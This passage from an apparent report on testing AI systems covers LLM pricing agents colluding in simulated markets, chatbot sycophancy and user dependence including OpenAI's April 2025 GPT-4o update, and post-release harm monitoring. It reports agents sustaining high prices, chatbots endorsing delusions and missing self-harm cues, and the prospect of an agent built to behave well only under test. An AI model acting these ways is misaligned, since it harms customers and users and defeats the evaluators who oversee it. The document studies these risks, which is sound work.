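Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. The DeepSeek results support this. The GPT-5-mini results are harder to interpret, because the first three prices are all above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers in each pair charged the average price, the demand formula implies that each seller in the patient pair earned about 24 and each seller in the mixed pair about 33, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. The difference in patience lowered the price but probably raised the sellers'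 profits.

The study also reports that collusion fades as sellers are added. Three patient DeepSeek agents priced 36 percent above the competitive level, four priced 11 percent above it, and five priced 3 percent above it. But these percentages use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which should fall as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, four agents priced 23 percent above the competitive level and five about 15 percent, so adding sellers helped customers less than the published figures suggest.

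### One agent, several rivals

Sellers may also use different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market and varied which models ran them. The models were from the cheapest tier of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, set to use as little reasoning as each allowed. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the Claude sellers' results in different markets.

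| Market | Claude sellers' average price | Claude sellers' profit-gain index | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.07 | 0.95 | 19 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.59 | 0.27 | 5 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.50 | 0.25 | 6 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.16 | 3 of 20 |

The same model, with the same instructions, helped keep prices at the monopoly level in one market and charged close to the competitive price in another. A vendor that had tested it only against DeepSeek would have badly mispredicted how it would price against Gemini.

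Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. The index can also be misleading. In markets with only GPT sellers it was −0.15, which suggests fierce competition, but the average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price.

Lee's account also suggests that the word "collusion" fits less clearly, because prices seem to have stayed high more from inertia than from a threat of retaliation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. The sellers adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then largely stopped. After that, when a competitor undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five.

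Prices also depend on how a seller connects a model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied sellers of identical products, for which the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received a summary of their own results every 25 periods, and replied with a range of prices and probabilities, drifted towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. They conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt will miss choices that determine the outcome.

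The prices that conventional algorithms set can also depend on which algorithm they compete against. In the same study, UCB, a standard learning rule that favours options it has tried less often, priced near the maximum against a copy of itself but ended up at competitive prices against five of six other algorithms.

### High prices without any threat

Sellers can reach high prices even if their software does not model rivals. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses a simple method that many firms use. The program estimates from its own past prices and sales how demand responds to price, charges the price that would be most profitable under that estimate, and repeats.

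The estimate leaves out competitors' prices, so it can mislead when prices move together. If both kiosks go from $2.00 to $2.20, each still sells 10 bottles, but only because the other raised its price too. A program that uses only its own kiosk's records would estimate that charging more doesn't reduce sales, and would raise the price again.

Baek and colleagues prove that the necessary correlation can arise even if the sellers start by trying prices randomly and independently. In their two-seller model, at least a quarter of the possible starting points lead to prices above the competitive level. If all sellers start around the same price below that level, prices can climb to the monopoly price. No seller punishes a price cut or expects to be punished for one, so an investigator who searched these programs for a retaliation strategy would not find one.

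### Simulated markets before release

Testing an agent on its own shows whether it can price competently. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because it found the best price in all three runs when it had no competitor. That test could not have predicted what two such agents would do together. Asking the agent does not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it answered no. As described earlier, replaying old market records is flawed because the recorded rivals cannot react.

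A vendor can instead run its agent in simulated markets against a stated range of rivals. The first should be a copy of the agent, because the vendor may sell the same agent to competitors. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case theoretically, with two sellers who rely on one pre-trained model. The range should also include other companies' models, conventional algorithms and simple rules such as always undercutting the last price.

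The number of combinations grows quickly. Four sellers choosing among four models can produce 35 different mixes, of which Lee tested 11, and each model can be prompted and given data in many ways. The language of the prompt may also matter. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, which proposes simulated markets as a tool for regulators, found different outcomes with English and Portuguese prompts.

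Each run counts as one trial, so if the vendor saw no collusion in 20 runs against one rival, it could say with 95 percent confidence that collusion would occur in fewer than 14 percent of such simulated markets. Runs must also be long enough for prices to settle. Bichler and colleagues found that some conventional algorithms took more than a million periods to settle at competitive prices, so a short test may record temporary pricing behavior or miss behavior that develops later.

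A vendor might try to reduce the risk by telling the agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, the patient pair's average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding an active new competitor lowered them further. Of these remedies, the vendor controls only the prompt, and a customer can usually rewrite it.

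Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that simulation can ever clear a pricing algorithm of collusion. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible market conditions, and those they choose may differ from the real ones. A dishonest vendor could also design an agent to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. These objections rule out a general certificate but not a narrower promise, such as that the index stayed below 0.2 in 95 percent of runs against five named rivals, with a specified prompt, price history and updating schedule. How useful that promise is to customers depends on whether real rivals resemble those five.

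### Low regret as a certificate

Hartline and colleagues, who proposed auditing sellers one at a time, would test whether each seller's regret is low. *Regret* is the extra profit a seller could have made by setting its prices differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same. If both kiosks charge $3, each has a regret of $1.25 per hour, because it could have earned that much more by charging $2.50. If both charge $2, neither has any regret. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation therefore accumulates regret.

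The proposed test uses *calibrated regret*, which asks about each price separately:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\;\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[u_t(p')-u_t(p)\right]$$

The seller charges price $p_t$ in each period $t$ of $T$ periods, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in period $t$. For every price $p$ that the seller used, the auditor finds the best single replacement $p'$ for the periods in which the seller charged $p$, and adds up the gains. A weaker standard compares the whole record with one fixed price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that a rival can manipulate algorithms into charging high prices if they meet only the weaker standard.

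The auditor cannot observe what a seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. The original method requires the algorithm to vary its prices at random, with some chance of using every available price, and estimates the unobserved profits from the results. The refined version relaxes that requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data.

The case for certification on this basis is strong in some respects. A seller can comply without knowing what software its rivals use or revealing its own source code. Hartline and colleagues show that any good pricing algorithm can collect the necessary data with little loss of performance. The test also doesn't require evidence of intent, so it could catch the mistaken demand estimates that Baek and colleagues describe. For some conventional algorithms, mathematicians have proved that calibrated regret shrinks towards zero against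 any rivals, so a vendor can promise this before release.

Language-model agents lack such a proof. Bichler and colleagues built a simple algorithm that imitates their more competitive type of agent, and found that some sequences of rival prices would give it persistent regret. A vendor could measure such an agent's regret in simulations, but the result would again depend on the choice of rivals. The full audit uses records from real use, so it cannot be completed before release.

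A further difficulty is that sellers can act as though their costs were higher than they are. If the kiosks behaved as though each bottle cost them $1, their competitive price would be $3, and both would pass the audit while charging the monopoly price for water that costs them nothing. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because a regulator can't know what costs a seller has in mind, though they suggest that platforms could log the costs that sellers enter into their software. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its price.

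Whether an audit detects collusion also depends on how much regret it tolerates. The kiosks' regret at $3 is 4 percent of their profit, although the price is 50 percent above the competitive one. An audit that tolerated regret of 5 percent would pass them. In Lee's market, by contrast, a seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting three rivals that charge the monopoly price, so an auditor would find collusion there much more easily.

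### Petrol stations and rented flats

Field researchers have to estimate what prices would have been without the software. Assad and three colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations without knowing which had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set their prices. Their main result, as Lee summarises it, is that in local markets with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

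The benchmark for competitive pricing here is similar stations that had not adopted the software, or whose rival had not. The pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station price more efficiently, because a lone adopter should then have benefited too. But the pattern does not identify the mechanism. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or made the error that Baek and colleagues describe. Some of the inferred adoption dates may also be wrong, and pairs in which both stations adopted may have differed from other pairs in ways that affected their margins.

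Many competing American landlords have used the same companies' software to set rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found that buildings with such software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, which could be efficient. To look for coordination, they estimated tenants' demand and compared two models of the landlords' behaviour. The model in which landlords with the same software acted as if they were maximising their joint profit fitted the data better than the one in which each landlord maximised its own.

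This comparison relies on assumptions about demand and about costs that researchers cannot observe directly. Baek and colleagues used the same demand estimates to simulate rentals in Greater Boston, but chose the costs so that actual rents counted as competitive. With lower costs, the same rents would look collusive. Simulated landlords using the simple estimation method then reached rents above the actual ones. This makes that mechanism plausible in a realistic market, but it can't establish whether Boston's actual rents were too high, because the researchers assumed they were not.

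To do better, a regulator would need more information than any single seller has. Besides the sellers' prices and costs, it would need their sales and some random variation in prices to estimate demand. For language-model agents, it would also need the model version, the prompt, the data each agent received and how often the agent updated its prices.

### The requirement of an agreement

Even convincing evidence of tacit collusion may not establish an offence. Lee noted in October 2026 that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In 1993, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". According to Hartline and colleagues, American courts will infer a conspiracy from parallel prices only if there is further evidence that the companies did not act independently. One reason for these limits is the lack of a workable remedy. As a judge, Stephen Breyer asked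 how a court could order a company to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. The regret audit comes close to requiring this, so making the audit compulsory would probably take new law.

The law applies more clearly to companies that share a vendor or exchange data. Hartline and colleagues cite the view that a third party acts illegally if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm known to raise prices above the competitive level. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, targeted the sharing of information among landlords. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek experiment partly supports this approach, since prices fell when one seller could no longer see the other's. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It does not cover two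 merchants who install pricing agents independently, because they have not entered a conspiracy.

Prosecutors have nevertheless warned companies not to blame their software. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance." It is less clear which company should be held responsible when several agents together produce a high price. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's high opening price seems to have kept the market price up, but the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and took more of the profit.

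## Gradual manipulation and dependence in chatbots

A user's reactions to a chatbot affect their later conversations with it. Someone who has taken a chatbot's advice for six months may ask it different questions, trust its answers more and check them less. Developers cannot determine before release whether a new model will have this effect by examining only its replies, because the effect is a change in the user.

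### How small effects add up

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a colleague is undermining her. She describes an incident to a chatbot, which replies that her suspicion is understandable. If she takes this as slight evidence and raises the odds by 5 percent, her estimate goes from 50 to 51.2 percent. No reviewer would object to the reply, but after 60 such exchanges her estimate would be 95 percent.

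A user who treats a chatbot's agreement as new evidence is making a mistake, because the chatbot knows only what she has told it. But the mistake is easy to make, and she may be reasoning well in every other respect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs perfectly but does not suspect the chatbot of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. She starts with 50 percent confidence in a claim and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds. Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, runaway false beliefs became more common as sycophancy increased. Because the simulation assumes how the user updates, it shows that such spirals can happen without poor reasoning, but not how common they are among real people.

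Harm from delegation can also build up. Asking a chatbot to word one difficult message does little harm, but someone who does it for every message may lose the habit of working out what they want to say, while friends and partners respond to sentiments the chatbot supplied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that people who act on distorted beliefs can end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs, and so drift further from what they value.

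A chatbot's own behaviour may also change as a conversation grows. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) tested models on real conversations from people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models' replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and 41.1 percent of the time when the models could see 350 more of the earlier messages.

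Memory across sessions could have a similar effect by carrying old agreements into each new conversation, but the evidence is weaker. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them or knew their background.

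### Persuasion, manipulation and chosen reliance

Changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm. Legitimate persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, as when a doctor explains the risks of smoking. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for example by exploiting a need for approval. In chosen reliance, a person knowingly hands over a task and would do so again on reflection. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The researchers see harm when a person ends up with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They do not count changed behaviour, deference or lost skills as harmful in themselves.

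This test is hard to apply to a transcript. A user might describe a quarrel with her partner, and the chatbot might reply that he is manipulative and she should leave him. If her account is accurate and she has wanted to leave for years, the reply may help her do what she already thinks right. If she left out her own part in the quarrel, the reply has reinforced a distorted view of it. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a reviewer would need to know what happened at home, what she values and perhaps how she will see the decision a year later.

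Users' own preferences don't settle the matter either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have wanted comfort, which is reasonable. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw such a chatbot without making them less susceptible to its advice. A developer therefore can't assume that users who have read a warning have chosen the influence that follows.

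### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flawed update described earlier passed the company's tests. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each and learns to write replies that score higher. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable replies.

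Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a known risk of testing changes one at a time, since three changes that each make a model slightly more flattering may all pass even though the combination should fail.

However, OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its offline benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured deception and invented facts more to track progress than to decide whether to stop a launch. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The good offline results therefore provided almost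 no evidence about the sycophancy that emerged.

Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that something was off. Some testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

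The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, and finished about 24 hours later. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

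OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

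These measures would probably catch a similar update, because much of the flattery was recognisable in single replies. A reply that congratulates someone for stopping their medication is bad whatever the other replies are like. But a sycophancy evaluation cannot show whether five days of flattery affected anyone's judgement afterwards.

The promise to look beyond short-term satisfaction has some experimental support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal state to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. An A/B test lasting a few days would have recorded a difference close to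 11 points.

### Distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of distorted judgement in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so nobody had to read users' private messages. In *reality distortion*, a user comes to believe something false, for instance because the chatbot agrees that the government is following them. In *value judgement distortion*, the user adopts the chatbot's moral judgement in place of their own, for instance about whether a friend is a bad person. In *action distortion*, the user does something that conflicts with their values, such as sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote and that they did not mean.

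A transcript usually shows only the *potential* for such distortion, because a chatbot may confirm a conspiracy theory to someone who remains unconvinced. Sharma and colleagues counted distortion as *actualised* when the conversation contained evidence that it had happened. Evidence of a distorted belief could be that the user acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. Evidence of a distorted action was often the user's regret. Some users who had sent a message drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

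| | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements. The last column gives daily figures for a large chatbot, based on their illustrative total of 100 million conversations a day, not Claude's actual count. It counts conversations rather than people, and one person in difficulty may have dozens.

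Sharma and colleagues think the actualised rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so, and people with a false belief may not know it is false. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also inflate such low rates. The differences between topics are larger and probably more reliable. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

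In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with actualised reality distortion. Conversations with actualised action distortion got a lower share, as expected, since the evidence for it often included regret. A model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid harm that users notice, but it might also learn to cause harm that goes unnoticed. However, the people who rate conversations are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

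Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a change caused only by new models should appear as a step. Conversations also shifted towards riskier topics, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have submitted fewer ratings about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The study's data are not enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

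For this report, the study's most important limit is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Their scale counts a conversation as mild if the chatbot flatters the user or lets a minor error pass. Someone who had a mild conversation every day for a year would add 365 conversations to the mild category and none to the figures in the table, even if their judgement had become much worse. The study therefore measures distortion visible within one conversation, which is closer to a recognisable event than to a cumulative harm.

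### Conversations with simulated users

Before release, a developer can at least test how a model behaves late in a long conversation. Moore and colleagues do this with 589 conversation histories from 18 people. The model under test writes a new reply to each of the person's messages, and another model checks the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

GPT-5.4 gave replies in the delusional category 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for the chatbots in the original conversations. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate on the same passages was 50.3 percent. The drop from 50.3 to 15.6 percent is a fairer measure of the improvement, and it is still large.

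As in deployment simulation, the person in the history cannot react to the new model. If the new model questions a delusion, the next message still comes from someone whose delusion an older chatbot had endorsed. Simulated users can respond to what the new model writes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds them from the posts of real Reddit users and has each one exchange 34 turns with three models. The researchers checked that the simulated users wrote like the people they imitated, but it is much harder to check that they would change their minds like those people.

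Other simulated users follow a script. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), one type of user grows emotionally dependent on the chatbot in stages. At an early stage, its instructions suggest that it mention ignoring a friend's call because it would rather talk to the chatbot. This is a good test of whether a chatbot encourages someone to call the friend back, but it can't show whether the chatbot would make anyone dependent, because the dependence is part of the script.

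Simulation can therefore support a promise about the model's replies. For example, a developer might report that after 300 messages from such a user, the model still encouraged contact with friends in at least 95 percent of test conversations. The developer should run some of these tests with months of stored memories, since *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* notes that simulated audits often use systems with no memory of the user. Even then, the tests would provide no evidence of how real users will change over those months.

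### Randomised trials lasting weeks

A randomised trial assigns people to chatbots at random, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start, and a large enough difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Three other trials, besides those already mentioned, used this method. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared people who got advice from GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships with people who chatted with it about hobbies.

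| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Little or no detectable effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friendliness, topic, memory | Emotional and social health (from friendliness) |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Time with others, intellectual humility |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, topic | Socialising (engaging voice against text) |
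| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute talk | Personal advice or hobbies | Well-being 2–3 weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Memory, survey information or neither | Closeness to the chatbot |

The clearest effects are on how people feel about the chatbot and about other people. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they did not spend less time with others.

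The difference in satisfaction is a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Nobody could tell which people the chatbot had affected, but a shift of this size could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

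Kirk and colleagues also found that friendlier chatbots increased attachment without detectably changing people's emotional or social health after four weeks. People who used the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. The researchers estimate that one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one.

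That last result is informative because the trial was large. The 95 percent interval for the effect on emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. The null results from Guingrich and Graziano are much weaker evidence. Their trial ended with about 78 people per group, which gave it about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction. An 80 percent chance would require about 390 people per group.

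Luettgau and colleagues asked people two to three weeks after they talked with GPT-4o whether they had followed its advice. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said yes. So did 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies, so the first figure alone overstates how much the personal advice mattered. The groups showed no lasting difference in average well-being, which could mean either that following the advice made little difference or that it helped some people and harmed others about equally.

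In the most quoted finding from Fang and colleagues, participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The differences between the randomly assigned versions of the chatbot were small and mixed. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group that didn't use a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

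Some chatbots also help people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students with an AI companion became less lonely than those without one. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a break-up still had a small benefit a month later. A trial should therefore be able to detect both benefits and harms.

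### From weeks to months

None of the trials in the table lasted longer than four weeks, and there is no reliable way to project their results over a longer period. If the loss of social satisfaction grew steadily from 0.19 points at three weeks, it would exceed three points on the seven-point scale after a year. If it had already levelled off, it would still be 0.19 points, and if people got used to the flattery, it might disappear. The trials contain examples of each pattern. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The appeal of the friendlier versions faded.

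A year-long trial would show whether a chatbot gradually manipulates people or makes them dependent, but the results would come too late to be useful for the model tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Developers who rely on such trials have to assume that a newer model would affect people in the same way.

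Observational studies can follow people for longer, but they have other problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people. Only 439 people, or 37 percent, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. If users whose lives had improved lost interest in the survey, the results could overstate the harm. And because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot, a decline in someone's social life could have caused the heavier use.

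We also learn little from trials about the people most at risk. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation partly for ethical reasons, and blocked any reply that their software flagged as harmful. These precautions are sensible, but the results apply to a safer setting than ordinary use. Even without such precautions, trials would be too small to rule out rare outcomes. If none of 2,000 participants developed a serious delusion, the rule of three would put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at 0.15 percent. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

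A four-week trial can support a bound on an average effect. A developer could promise, for example, that adults like those in the trial will on average be no more than a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier after four weeks with the new model than with the old one. A short trial can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main trial.

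### Risk factors and outcomes

Because measuring harm to users is slow, some researchers propose measuring chatbot behaviour that might cause it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft paper by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), defines eight such risk factors, including claiming to have emotions, presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to always agree with the user. A classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious replies, and a language model confirms or rejects each one. On replies that a person had labelled, about 86 percent of the flags were correct, and the system found about 76 percent of the instances of the risk factors.

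The researchers also applied the system to 6,237 chatbot replies from the *DelusionEval* conversations and found that the risk factors clustered. When a reply encouraged the user's attachment, for instance, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. An average rate across all replies would not show this. If 1 percent of replies contain a risk factor, that could mean one in every hundred replies to each user, or every reply to one user in a hundred.

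Akpinar and colleagues say that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that linking patterns of behaviour to users' outcomes will require separate studies. The existing evidence for such links is often ambiguous. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations in which chatbots used certain tactics were twice as long as those without them. The tactics may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more opportunities to use any tactic.

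The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to the kind of study needed, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour. Their friendlier versions simulated emotions and claimed to have lived through human experiences, which are two of the eight risk factors. Attachment was highest at a moderate level of friendliness and lower at the strongest, which many people found off-putting. A developer that reduced its chatbot's friendliness from the strongest level to the moderate one would presumably reduce the number of risk factors in its replies, but would increase users' attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

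A developer can measure risk factors in long test conversations before release and promise to keep them below a stated rate. To promise anything about users' loneliness or judgement after six months, the developer would also need a six-month trial that randomly assigned people to chatbots with different rates of these risk factors. The trial would have to use an earlier model, so the promise would hold only if people respond to the new model in the same way.

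## Detecting aggregate harm after release

Once a system is in use, its developer no longer has to guess what users will ask, who will apply for a job or how rival sellers will respond. The developer can measure the harm directly if it records the right data from the start. But that data comes from real people, some of whom are harmed while the developer is still collecting it.

### Setting up a monitor

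Live monitoring has five steps: choose an outcome, record the exposure, set a baseline, compare, and decide what to do about any difference.

The developer should choose which outcome to measure before it sees the data, because otherwise it can pick whichever measure looks better. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the program's false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants. COMPAS's developer replied, using the same data, that the program met another standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same chance of reoffending in every group.

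The measure of exposure should reflect how people encounter the harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. Because Pinterest counts views and not posts, a harmful image with a million views adds far more to the estimate than one that nobody saw. Pinterest samples popular and risky-looking items more heavily, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. For the same number of labels, this method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

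A baseline is the rate to expect if nothing is wrong. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tracked how many babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth. They used hospital records from 2001 to 2004 to set separate baselines for first-time mothers and others, then compared births in 2005 against them. Many AI developers have no such records.

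Pinterest compares weekly averages and alerts staff when the rate moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. In three policy areas, that is 5 to 6.5 percent of the usual rate. An alert may be false, so staff relabel the same items and send experts the ones that most influence the result. Other monitors often do not report such a check. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 studies that watched for vaccine side effects in near real time, and two-thirds did not report a more rigorous follow-up of the signals they detected.

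### Staged release and comparison groups

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the system to a growing share of users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this for AI models because it allows more time to find problems and limits the harm they do in the meantime. A staged release yields much better evidence if the developer picks the early users at random and compares them with everyone else. Streaming companies do this with new software, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). They install the new version on a tiny random group of devices, and if it produces more errors than the old one, they halt the release and restore the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how the test can stop a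 release automatically at Netflix.

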